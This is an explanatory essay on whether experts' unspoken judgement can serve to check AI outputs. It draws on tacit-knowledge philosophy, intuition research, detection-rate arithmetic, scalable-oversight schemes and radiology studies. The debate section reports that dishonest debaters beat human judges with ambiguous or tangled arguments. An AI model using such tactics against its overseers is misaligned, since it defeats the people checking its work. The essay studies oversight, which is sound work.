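# Can people oversee AI outputs using expertise they cannot put into words?

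## What unspoken expertise is and what checking AI work requires

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do or judge but cannot fully state. Experienced people rely on it when they sense that something is off in a piece of work before they can say what. More and more of the work they check comes from AI systems. This checking is usually called oversight, which means that people review an AI system's outputs and can reject, correct or escalate them. How useful tacit knowledge is for oversight depends on what kind of knowledge it is and on how good a check must be to be worth having.

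One well-documented case of such a judgement comes from physics and concerns a paper written by a human. The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent some 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, sent a small group of them a paper by a physics professor that attacked the orthodox design of their detectors. One respondent remarked that the paper was professionally done and that the man plainly knew how to write one. The physicists still recognised it as fringe work and declined to study it further. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) lists the reasons for the refusals: the respondents had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's contributors seemed mostly to cite one another, the style was subtly wrong, and attacks on relativity were outdated. Collins added, from his own knowledge of the field, that years of training had already directed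 the physicists' attention elsewhere.

Collins and Thorne count nearly all of this as tacit. That seems too broad, since the physicists gave most of these reasons when Collins asked. They could not say how much weight each reason carried. Collins and Thorne note that someone could build an index of self-citation, but it is hard to know where to set the cut-off. No one checked the verdicts against later outcomes, and one respondent volunteered that he might be missing an unknown Einstein. The case is good evidence that experts make such judgements quickly and agree on them, but it does not show whether the judgements are accurate.

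A senior engineer who distrusts an AI-written change before finding the fault would be doing much the same thing. But an expert's sense of what to distrust can also miss a change, as happened with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Version 6.15 includes a patch credited to the developer Sasha Levin that a language model wrote in full, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. The maintainer who accepted it, posting as nevets (2025) in *ReviewGPT*, explained that he had missed the unexplained removal of a small performance annotation because he assumed Levin had written the patch and would not lightly have removed such a thing without mentioning it. The removal was probably harmless, but the maintainer relied on knowing the author to sense what needed a second look, and he was wrong about who the author was. Several of the physicists' cues also concerned who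 had written the paper and where it had appeared, and AI output comes without that information or under somebody else's name.

Polished AI output can also mislead checkers. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, said that flawed AI proofs often looked perfect on the surface but contained subtle errors that, once spotted, turned out to be stupid ones no human would have made. He contrasted this with the mathematician's "smell" for an argument that does not add up. Tao was describing the systems of 2025, but the difficulty is more general, because checkers developed that sense on human mistakes.

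### Polanyi, Ryle and Collins

The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) had already explained how this works. A cyclist relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole. Polanyi called the awareness of the whole focal and the awareness of the parts subsidiary, and held that nobody can have both kinds of awareness of the same thing at once. Recognizing a familiar face works the same way. People do it at a glance, yet any description they give would fit millions of others. The British police of the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, but even that was only one clue among several. Polanyi saw medical diagnosis as similar, since a student can learn the symptoms from a textbook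 but still has to learn at the bedside how to apply them.

Polanyi also drew on experiments, including one in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when questioned, they named the wrong ones. So a person can have knowledge that only their behaviour reveals, and can give a false account of a sound judgement. An expert's stated reasons are then poor evidence for or against the expert's verdict.

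Motion studies can identify the muscular acts in a skill, but Polanyi did not think this made the knowledge explicit, because the cyclist could ride before anyone did the study. He added that such studies are always incomplete, since a learner who has mastered the separate acts must still discover the knack of combining them. He also claimed that a performer who attends wholly to the parts cannot perform at all. If that also holds for judgement, making reviewers itemise their reasons while they review could make them worse at reviewing.

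In the 1940s the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had already drawn a related distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is the case. He argued that knowing how does not reduce to knowing that, and wrote that no stupid player could be made clever merely by being told a set of truths. His main argument was a regress. If acting intelligently always required considering a rule first, nobody could ever begin, because considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly, and so would require another rule. In a variant of the argument, a student understands an argument's premises and conclusion but fails to see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a premise stating that it does, and the student accepts this too but still fails to see it. A reviewer with a checklist is in a similar position, because somebody has to see that a criterion applies to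 the case at hand, and if a further criterion says when to apply it, somebody has to see that this one applies too.

Philosophers have disputed this argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reviews their replies. Carl Ginet observed that people act on what they know without first contemplating it, as when someone turns a doorknob to leave a room, so the regress need never start. Others hold that knowing how to swim is just knowing that a certain way of moving is a way to swim, provided one grasps this fact in a practical manner. Critics find the idea of a "practical manner" obscure. Julia Tanney, in the same encyclopedia's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, thinks much of this debate misreads Ryle, who used "knowing how" and "knowing that" in a technical sense. The debate doesn't have to be settled for the purposes of oversight,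 because even if a skill is knowledge of a fact, the person who has it may not be able to write that fact down for someone else.

Collins's contribution was to break the category up. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds:

- **Relational tacit knowledge** is tacit for no deep reason. People keep secrets, or it does not occur to them that a newcomer needs telling, as happened among the early laser builders Collins studied. In a software team it might be the fact, familiar to everyone and absent from every document, that one column of a database has been unreliable for years.
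- **Somatic tacit knowledge** has to do with what human bodies and brains can do. Balancing on a bicycle is the standard example. The rider cannot explain it, but science in principle can.
- **Collective tacit knowledge** belongs to a social group, and people learn it only by taking part in the group's life. Collins's example is the master baker. Machines can take over a great deal of what a baker does, but on his account they cannot take over the judgement of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable.

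The baker's case is closest to oversight, because a checker of AI work also decides what is acceptable. Collins and Thorne place the physicists' dismissal of the fringe paper in the same category. They argue that language models lack this knowledge because specialists share it by talking in closed groups, while models learn mainly from text. They concede that a model might by chance learn similar criteria from written sources alone, so their argument does not rule out a model that reaches the same verdicts.

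### Why the expert is silent

Collins says that the three kinds mostly occur together and feel alike to the person who has them. That makes it easy to confuse three situations that call for different responses.

Sometimes expertise is unspoken because nobody has written it down yet, and experts can explain it if asked. The physicists explained much of what they knew about the fringe paper as soon as Collins asked them.

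Sometimes an expert cannot state what they know, even when pressed, but other people may be able to. The subjects in the shock experiment could not name the syllables they were reacting to, but the experimenters could, because they controlled the syllables and recorded the reactions. Similarly, a researcher with enough of a reviewer's recorded verdicts might work out what the reviewer responds to without the reviewer's help.

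Some knowledge may be impossible for anyone to state. If so, no rubric (a written list of criteria for grading work), however long, could replace the person who has that knowledge. Collins's collective tacit knowledge is the leading candidate, though he says only that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee" and allows that some genius may do so tomorrow. A machine might still learn what nobody can state, which is why *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends considering human judges for tasks where learning methods cannot recover the tacit part.

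An expert who says "I just know" might be in any of these positions, or might be mistaken. Only testing the judgements themselves will show whether they are wrong.

### What a check has to do

A useful check catches bad outputs, passes good ones, and keeps up with the AI system's volume of output. The detection rate is the share of bad outputs that a checker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs flagged. Neither is informative alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. Measuring either one requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer or a later outcome against which to score the checker's judgement.

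Ordinary experience rarely provides enough information to measure how well people catch bad AI work. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people on AI-assisted software development, 99.1% of respondents had at least once accepted AI code that later revealed a subtle bug, and 78.5% had done so more than once or twice. Only 25.0% reported thoroughly reading every line before running it. Misses are evidently common, but a detection rate can't be calculated because the survey figures don't include how much bad code respondents had stopped or how much good code they had rejected.

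A third measure, d-prime, describes how well a judge separates good from bad, whatever the judge's readiness to raise an alarm. Suppose that every output gives a reviewer some degree of suspicion, that suspicion of good outputs varies along a bell curve, and that suspicion of bad ones follows a curve of the same width shifted upwards. D-prime is the size of the shift in standard deviations:

d-prime = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

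Here z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve. When d-prime is zero, the curves coincide and the reviewer is guessing. A reviewer with a d-prime of 1, shown one good and one bad output side by side, would pick the bad one about 76% of the time.

Suppose this reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, 20 of them bad, and flags 10% of the good ones. The z-value of 10% is −1.28. Adding 1 gives −0.28, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 39%. The reviewer therefore catches about 8 of the bad outputs and misses 12. The reviewer also flags 98 good outputs, so roughly one flag in 14 is correct.

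Being stricter or more lenient does not rescue the reviewer, as the same arithmetic shows for other settings:

| d-prime | Good outputs flagged | Bad outputs flagged | Real catches (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 10% | 39% | 8 | 98 |
| 1 | 61% | 90% | 18 | about 600 |
| 2 | 10% | 76% | 15 | 98 |
| 3 | 1% | 75% | 15 | 10 |

Doing better than chance is therefore not enough to make a check usable, but it has some value. About 7% of flagged outputs are bad, compared with 2% of all outputs, so taking 106 second looks to find 8 faults could be worthwhile where a missed fault would do great harm and a second look is quick. But a second look at an unexplained flag tends to be slow, because the reviewer cannot say where the fault lies. If each flag took an hour to investigate, finding each real fault would take more than 13 hours on average.

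The result also depends heavily on how often the AI system fails. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs were bad, the same reviewer would catch 78 of them and raise 80 false alarms, so about half the flags would be right. If only 2 were bad, there would be more than 100 false alarms for each catch. An expert whose hunches were trusted on an error-prone system could therefore seem unreliable on a better one, with no change in skill.

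Reviewers also have to cope with volume. Corbet (2025), in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*, describes Linux maintainers who already felt overloaded and feared receiving many more patches that their submitters did not understand. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, said the increase had begun. One response was to push work back to the sender. Al Viro wanted every patch, whatever its origin, to have somebody behind it who could stand up to active questioning. Hildenbrand (2026), in *[PATCH] docs/mm*, later proposed telling contributors unfamiliar with the kernel's memory-management code not to send AI-generated content, arguing that it "shifts the real work onto reviewers". Engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said they tend to delegate work to AI when it is low-stakes or when they "can relatively easily sniff-check" its correctness. This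 keeps reviewing manageable, but it doesn't establish how often those quick checks are right.

Whether people can use this kind of expertise to check AI work depends on three questions. The first is reliability, meaning how well people's unexplained judgements separate good AI work from bad, and whether they learned those judgements under conditions that make intuition trustworthy. The second is elicitation and testing, meaning how much of an expert's unstated knowledge others can draw out, and how anyone can score a judge who gives no reasons. The third is transmission. People have mostly acquired such judgement by doing the work alongside those who already had it, and it is unclear where the next generation of checkers will learn it if AI does that work instead.

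## Theoretical arguments for and against trusting an unexplained judgement

The best-known account of how an unexplained judgement can be reliable comes from research on firefighters. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how fire commanders made good decisions with no time to compare plans. They had expected commanders to weigh two options, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that commanders usually came up with only one and needed no other. Klein explains this with the recognition-primed decision model. The commander recognises a familiar kind of situation, which brings a plausible action to mind, and then imagines carrying the action out. If it seems to work, the commander goes ahead. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, and turns to the next most plausible action only if no easy adjustment will do.

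Recognition is the tacit part, since commanders can imagine a plan step by step but often can't name the signs that prompted it. A code reviewer's unease about a change is also recognition, and the reviewer can check it by tracing what would happen if the program ran. Rejecting the change on unease alone skips the check that normally follows recognition.

Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. Masters who glance at a board also recall it better than novices do, but Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015) that this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed randomly instead of in a position that occurs in real games. So the skill depends on the material that the masters learned from.

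### When intuition earns trust

Kahneman's distrust of intuitive judgement began in the Israeli army, where as a young man he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt certain. In 1970 the psychologist Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a simple formula to each clinician's verdicts. On new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used only the clinician's own habits of judgement but applied them consistently.

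Kahneman and Klein spent several years looking for disagreements about intuition, found few, and concluded that it deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must offer cues that reliably accompany what the person is judging, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The person need not be able to name the cues. An experienced fire commander's bad feeling about a building is worth heeding because a building about to collapse very probably gives some sign of it. A trader's feeling about a share is worth much less, since the price already reflects any public information that could predict it. Cues can also be useful without being certain, as in poker, where players acquire real skill even though they lose many good bets.

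Confidence is not one of the conditions for trusting an intuition. Kahneman and Klein hold that people cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill. Confidence depends largely on whether the available information is consistent, and weak, repetitive evidence often is. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Some writers include experience in their definition of intuition. *We know more than we can tell*, for example, defines it as a feeling that comes quickly, rests on long experience and has an unconscious rationale. This leaves out the troublesome case, in which the feeling comes just as quickly without relevant experience.

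Kahneman and Klein credit experts with noticing when a case fits no familiar pattern, an ability that matters for oversight. An experienced reviewer who says an output looks odd may well be right. A reviewer who claims to be sure it is wrong is also describing their own state of mind, which people judge poorly. Odd work is also not always bad, especially when it comes from a system that works differently from people.

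Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, attributed much of the disagreement about experts to which fields researchers studied. Decision researchers had mainly studied judges of behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had studied people in static fields such as physics. In the evidence he reviewed, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants did well, while stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly. Experts tended to do well when they judged things rather than behaviour, when those things were stable, when the task was repeated and gave feedback, and when they could break the problem into parts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were in both groups. Auditors can be good at assessing accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think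 it is the norm, so a reviewer's job title is little help in deciding which of their hunches to trust.

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, written for Forum AI, a company that builds expert-based evaluations of AI models, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) cite both Shanteau and Kahneman and Klein in support of using experts for this purpose. They list intelligence analysis and legal reasoning among the fields that arguably meet the conditions for reliable expert judgement, although Shanteau included intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers. Some tasks within those fields may still qualify, but this would have to be shown for each task.

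Practice can also teach the wrong lesson. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician in New York who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were obvious. He felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands and carried the disease from one patient to the next, so his diagnoses were invariably right. Robin Hogarth calls an environment wicked when feedback is misleading, poor or absent, and kind when it is accurate and plentiful. Hogarth and colleagues add that even good learning fails if the setting where people learn differs systematically from the one where they apply it, and they suggest comparing the two directly.

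### Whether AI output meets the conditions

Most reviewers trained on human mistakes, so the value of their intuitions depends partly on how closely AI mistakes resemble human ones. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared the two on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They used wrong answers from more than 1,700 people and two language models, one of them run at three levels of reasoning effort. For about half of the wrong answers, they found a small change to the correct solution program that would produce exactly that answer.

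People and models made mistakes that were similar in form. Both tended to adopt rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples, and both most often went wrong by tying the answer to the wrong feature of the puzzle. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine ones. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen machine error as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one (0.5 is chance). AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.77 for the model configurations that were less accurate than people, but only from 0.57 to 0.63 for the two that were more accurate, which was not reliably above chance.

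But people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Success rates across puzzles correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 between humans and models, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations. A reviewer's sense of what a mistake looks like may therefore carry over to AI better than their sense of where mistakes are likely. A busy reviewer who relies on the second sense may miss AI mistakes by skimming the parts a competent colleague would never get wrong. The evidence is indirect, since nobody in the study was checking anyone's work, and the classifiers saw only coarse features of the programs. Grid puzzles also leave less room for strange mistakes than the flawed AI proofs that Terence Tao described.

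*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes model abilities as having a different "shape" from human ones. GPT-4, for example, was much less accurate at a counting task when the right answer was an improbable number, which would not make the task harder for a person. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examines how people use one answer from a model to judge what other questions it can handle. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people misjudged where the models would succeed.

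Some of the cues that reviewers use no longer indicate quality, or now indicate the opposite. Careful prose, for example, used to be weak evidence of careful research. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, using a detector to identify those probably written with a language model's help. More complex writing went with a lower chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for these papers, but a higher chance for the rest. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The study doesn't prove cause, and the detector works from abstracts and misses heavily edited text. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality.

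If ornate prose has changed from a good sign to a bad one, readers who knew which papers had AI help could learn to treat it as a warning. Without that knowledge, they face a mix of papers in which it is sometimes a good sign and sometimes a bad one. The outlook is worse if rewriting removes the information altogether. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) distinguishes a shift that readers could learn to correct for from a loss that no reader could repair. In one example, a model trained on human text gave two online comments scores of 0.33 and 0.93. After a language model polished them, the scores were 0.04 and 0.01, so two very different messages looked nearly the same. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) calls the scientific version of this "polished mediocrity", though it notes that experienced readers sometimes pick up stronger signals than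 automated detectors do. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to fall back on authors' reputations and institutions, much as the Linux maintainer relied on knowing who had sent the patch.

New cues would matter less if reviewers could learn them quickly, but the feedback they get is often slow and one-sided. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of a manager who sees how well the people he hired perform but not how the rejected candidates would have done. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects an AI output usually doesn't find out whether it would have worked, so false alarms go uncorrected. Faults in accepted outputs may surface months later or not at all. A reviewer could even make a mild version of the typhoid error by sending back sound work, receiving a different version and taking the difference as proof that the first one was wrong.

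The models also change while reviewers are learning about them. If faults take six months to surface and a team moves to a new model every three months, each lesson concerns a model two versions old. Even a change of settings can matter. When LeGris and colleagues raised one model's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of its errors that came from relying on the wrong feature rose from about 43% to 62%. Hogarth and colleagues accept that a changing environment can still be kind if the change follows a pattern that people can learn, as the seasons do. For example, reviewers might learn that each new model makes fewer crude mistakes and that the remaining ones are harder to spot, but only if that is the pattern.

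Not all AI output is a wicked environment. Good tests give feedback on code within seconds, and someone who reviews AI work all day sees more cases in a month than a fire commander sees in years. Hogarth has also used simulations to create kind environments, in which people experienced many outcomes in quick succession and their judgements became quite accurate. Organisations could similarly train reviewers on AI outputs with known faults.

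Even where the conditions hold, an environment regular enough to train an expert may also be regular enough to train a machine. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) proposes studying successful experts partly to find tasks suitable for automation. Kahneman and Klein think algorithms clearly beat people at two extremes. When cues are very weak, algorithms do better because they are consistent, and when cues are very strong, because they have no lapses of attention. But building such an algorithm requires a reliable list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and stable conditions. Human intuition therefore still has a role where real cues exist and people have learned them, but nobody has yet listed the cues or collected enough outcomes to train a replacement.

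### What an unspoken check adds to a written one

A rubric can only catch the kinds of fault that its writers thought of. An experienced reader reacts to the whole piece of work and may notice a fault that no criterion mentions. This is the main argument for keeping such a reader even when the rubric is more accurate overall. Larrick and Feiler describe a study of skin diagnosis that adds to this argument. Trainee doctors made more accurate diagnoses if they read a list of the visible features before looking at the photograph, but family doctors and dermatologists were less accurate with the list than when they looked in their usual way. All the listed features were present, but only some were relevant. This supports Polanyi's worry that attention to the parts can spoil a skilled performance, at least for lists of this kind.

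How much the reader adds depends on which faults the reader catches. Suppose a rubric misses 20% of faults and an expert misses 50%. Out of 100 faults, the rubric lets 20 through. If the expert's misses are independent of the rubric's, the expert catches half of those 20, and only 10 faults escape both. If the expert catches only faults that the rubric catches too, all 20 still escape and the expert has added nothing. In the best case, the expert's 50 catches include all 20 of the rubric's misses, and no fault escapes. In general, with *r* as the correlation between the rubric's misses and the expert's,

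share of faults that escape both = 10% + 20% × *r*

where *r* can run from −0.5 to 0.5 for these two miss rates. A correlation of 0.25 would leave 15 faults undetected.

An expert's value as a second checker therefore depends on how many faults they catch that the rubric misses, rather than on their overall detection rate. An expert who catches 75% of all faults, all of which the rubric also catches, is less useful than one who catches only 30% of all faults but finds 12 of the 20 that the rubric misses. Adding an expert also increases false alarms. If the rubric wrongly flags 5% of good outputs and the expert independently flags 10%, together they flag 14.5%.

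Independence is hard to achieve. Often the expert helped to write the rubric, or has applied it for so long that it has shaped what they notice. Some faults are also hard to see, so any two checkers are likely to miss the same ones. LeGris and colleagues found that the models they tested had difficulty with much the same puzzles, while people had difficulty with different ones. If the same is true of checking, a person's misses will overlap less with a model's than another model's would. That would be one reason to want a human as the second checker when the first is a model.

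### Picking the best-looking output

Developers also use checkers' scores to choose among outputs. They may generate many answers and keep the one that scores highest, or train a model to produce answers that score well. Both methods favour outputs that the checkers have overrated.

Write a judge's score as the output's true quality plus an error, both measured from their averages:

score = quality + error

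Assume that quality and error are independent, that both follow a normal distribution and that they have equal variances. Suppose an output scores well above average. Quality and error enter the sum in the same way and vary equally, so nothing in the total favours one explanation over the other, and on average each accounts for half of the excess. Without equal variances, the part due to quality is

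var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

so if the error variance is four times the quality variance, only a fifth of the excess is real.

If the judge's errors have the same variance as quality, the best score out of 100 outputs will be about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above average, but only about 1.8 of that is quality. A perfect judge would have found an output 2.5 above average, so the imperfect judge gets about 70% of the possible gain but expects twice the actual gain. Picking from 1,000 outputs raises the actual gain to about 2.3 and raises the overestimate by the same amount. These figures assume normally distributed errors, which is lenient. If very large errors are far more common than very large differences in quality, the top scores consist mostly of error.

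People don't naturally make this correction. Kahneman and Klein ask the reader to guess the final college grades of a student who could read fluently at four. Most people guess grades as impressive as the early reading, although the two are only loosely related. A reviewer who sees that an output has the highest score in its batch could make the same mistake.

An unexplained judgement can help here if it played no part in the selection. Suppose a rubric picked the best of 100 outputs, and an expert whose errors are unrelated to the rubric's then scores the winner. The expert's score will average about 1.8, compared with 3.5 from the rubric, and the gap shows how much of the rubric's score was error. This protection is lost once developers use the expert's approvals to train or select outputs, because they then also favour outputs the expert wrongly approves. Those errors are harder to find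 when the expert gives no reasons. Written criteria also stop being an independent check once developers select outputs by them.

### Oversight through written steps

Some researchers hope to avoid relying on a single hard judgement by dividing it into easier ones. This is one approach to scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and point out flaws in each other's cases, and a human decides which is right. Factored cognition breaks a hard problem into pieces small enough to solve without working through the whole. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised form of factored cognition in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. To check a long proof, the person at the top might give each lemma to a copy,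 and each copy might pass single steps to further copies, whose answers it would use to report back on the lemma.

The usual objection is named after the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who reportedly heard a difficult problem, knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one. *Intuition*, an essay on factored cognition, quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah giving this as a reason for doubt: "It seems like you need these magic flashes of intuition." If people can't state this kind of insight in steps, a tree of people exchanging stated steps may never reach it. The objection applies more strongly to finding answers than to checking them, since other mathematicians later proved many of Ramanujan's results by ordinary means. But it still applies to checking when only an expert would sense the fault.

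*Intuition* replies that these schemes still depend on unexplained judgement. In debate, a human has to judge the final statement, and in HCH, each person has to turn the answers from below into their own answer. Neither scheme breaks these steps down further. The essay also argues that all thinking consists of "primitives", operations whose workings are hidden from the thinker, and that people say "intuition" when they can't justify the result afterwards. A chess professional has primitives for evaluating positions, and most people have one for predicting where a thrown ball will land. On this view, Ramanujan was different only in having unusually powerful primitives.

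The reply answers the objection that the schemes leave no room for insight, but it also limits them. People build new primitives through talent and long experience, possibly thousands of hours, which according to the essay is far more than either scheme can provide while it runs. The schemes can get around this by starting with someone who is already an expert. Written steps then reduce how much the expert has to judge without explanation, but the scheme still depends on the expert at the top of the tree to judge the rest well. Ryle's student, who accepted every premise but missed the conclusion, could not do this.

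Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to that last judgement as well. A judge of debates can develop sound intuitions about who is right only by judging many debates and learning the answers afterwards. Without that training, a judge may respond to the wrong things. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists some known failures in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda. In OpenAI's early experiments with human debaters, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language, or by building arguments so tangled that nobody could find the flaw. Researchers proposed cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity. A newer scheme, prover-estimator debate, is designed to avoid the tangled arguments in theory, and AISI wants someone to try it with human participants.

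Much of AISI's agenda concerns the human judge. It asks whether training works better if developers give more weight to confident judgements, pool several raters' judgements, or let raters discuss a case first or take longer over it. It also asks whether people ignore AI assistance or follow it uncritically, and how auditors can stay alert when nearly everything they see is fine. Research on intuition suggests caution about weighting by confidence, because people are often confident for bad reasons. One of AISI's variants gives less weight to raters whose confidence has poorly matched their accuracy. This is safer, but developers need a record of right answers to measure that match.

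Pooling removes only the errors that raters do not share. In the earlier example, where quality and error have equal variances, suppose half of the error variance comes from biases common to all raters. Averaging ten raters then lowers the part of a high score that is due to error from a half to about 35%, and adding more raters cannot bring it below a third. AISI also asks whether AI models give surface signs of trustworthiness, like the tone and crispness by which laypeople judge human experts. The reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found in scientific prose is a reason to doubt that the familiar signs will be reliable for AI, and AISI suggests looking inside the models for better ones.

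AISI assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle establish. For some work, nobody can establish it in time to be useful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith considers how people could evaluate AI systems that do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. He distinguishes fields by how people check the results. In some, they check whether a single number improves. In what he calls normal science, they can use experiments and mathematics to correct their mistakes. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and some alignment work, they can only think about a claim and argue over it. He considers the human record in conceptual research weak, because disagreements last so long. This is what one would expect by Kahneman and Klein's standard, since people who rarely learn whether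 they were right have little chance to train their intuition. It is a problem for oversight because conceptual work is also hard to reduce to a rubric, so overseers most need unexplained judgement in the kind of work where they have least reason to trust it.

Carlsmith does not think direct judgement is worthless even there. Philosophers often agree on whether an argument is new or an objection forceful while disagreeing about the conclusion. Recognising good work may also be enough to get an AI system to work at the level of the best humans. But he points out that people who assess a colleague's work usually know something about the colleague too, such as that they are honestly trying to get it right. He compares this to a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is too detailed and consistent for that suspect to have made up, whereas the same story from a superintelligence would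 prove nothing. Carlsmith would therefore combine judgement of the output with study of the system that produced it. To get some feedback in conceptual fields, he also suggests deliberately putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and seeing whether AI assistance helps those people find them.

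## Medical studies of staff who sense trouble before they can name it

Doctors and nurses find out whether their hunches were right more often than people in conceptual research do, because a biopsy, a later scan or a death can confirm or refute a hunch. Researchers have therefore scored medical staff's unexplained judgements against what happened to the patients. These studies test the human ability, and most gave the staff no AI output to check. The staff judged the kinds of scans and patients they had trained on, so the results don't show how well the same people would spot a language model's mistakes.

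### Half a second with a mammogram

The method goes back to the 1970s, when Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, too briefly for anyone to search the image. According to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, experienced radiologists still noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities, with a d-prime of about 1, where zero is chance.

Karla Evans and colleagues later did the same with mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, in work described in *Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018). Radiologists saw images of both breasts, some of which contained a subtle mass or a distortion of the tissue. Their d-prime was about 0.7 after 250 milliseconds and about 1 after 2,000. Novices did no better than chance. In another task, the radiologists saw each image for half a second, then marked the abnormality on a blank outline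 of the breast. Their marks were no more accurate than random clicks, so they seemed to know that something was wrong without knowing where.

If these radiologists had the workload of the reviewer described earlier, with 20 bad cases in 1,000, and wrongly flagged 10% of the good ones, they would catch about 6 of the 20 at a d-prime of 0.7 and about 8 at a d-prime of 1. Flagging at random would catch 2. With unlimited time, radiologists reached a d-prime of 1.9 on one of Evans's sets of images, which would mean catching about 15. It is remarkable that experts can catch roughly half as many bad cases from a glimpse as from a proper look, but a glimpse is still a poor check because it misses most of them.

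A reader's sense that a mammogram is abnormal would be easier to investigate if it came with a location, and Carrigan and colleagues doubted that it comes without one. They showed 12 experienced readers 160 mammograms, half of which contained a single mass, and asked them to click on it. In dense breasts, where masses are hard to see, detection after 250 milliseconds was weak (d-prime 0.44). Yet when readers correctly reported a mass, they clicked on it about 11% of the time, compared with 4.4% by chance. Counting near misses raised this to 20%, compared with 9% by chance. Some apparent cases of detecting a mass without locating it are lucky guesses, because a reader who guesses "abnormal" and happens to be right will then click at random. In dense breasts, Carrigan and colleagues found no more of these cases than guessing would produce.

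The two sets of results may both be right, because Evans's images included distortions with no clear edge, while Carrigan used only distinct masses. Evans and colleagues also found that radiologists did better than chance (a d-prime of 0.59) with images of the healthy-looking breast of a woman who had cancer in the other one. Those images contained no mass to find, so the radiologists must have been responding to something else. Evans's explanation is that experts quickly take in the texture of the whole image.

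### Cancers that nobody can see yet

If the texture of a whole breast can indicate cancer, it might do so before a tumour is visible. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 breast-imaging specialists 200 mammograms of single breasts for half a second each. The specialists rated how abnormal each one looked on a scale from 0 to 100. The images came in five groups of 40, including scans that showed no visible sign of cancer, even in hindsight, from women who developed it within about two years.

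The table gives the median reader's AUC for telling each group from normal scans. The last two columns convert that AUC to d-prime and to the number of bad cases out of 20 that such a reader would catch while wrongly flagging 10% of the good ones. Both conversions assume, as before, two bell curves of equal width.

| What the radiologists glimpsed | Median AUC | Approximate d-prime | Caught, of 20 |
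|---|---|---|---|
| Visible cancer | 0.81 | 1.3 | 10 |
| Cancer that was missed but is visible in hindsight | 0.65 | 0.5 | 4 to 5 |
| Healthy breast opposite a cancer | 0.64 | 0.5 | 4 to 5 |
| Scan taken before any visible sign | 0.555 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Pure guessing | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

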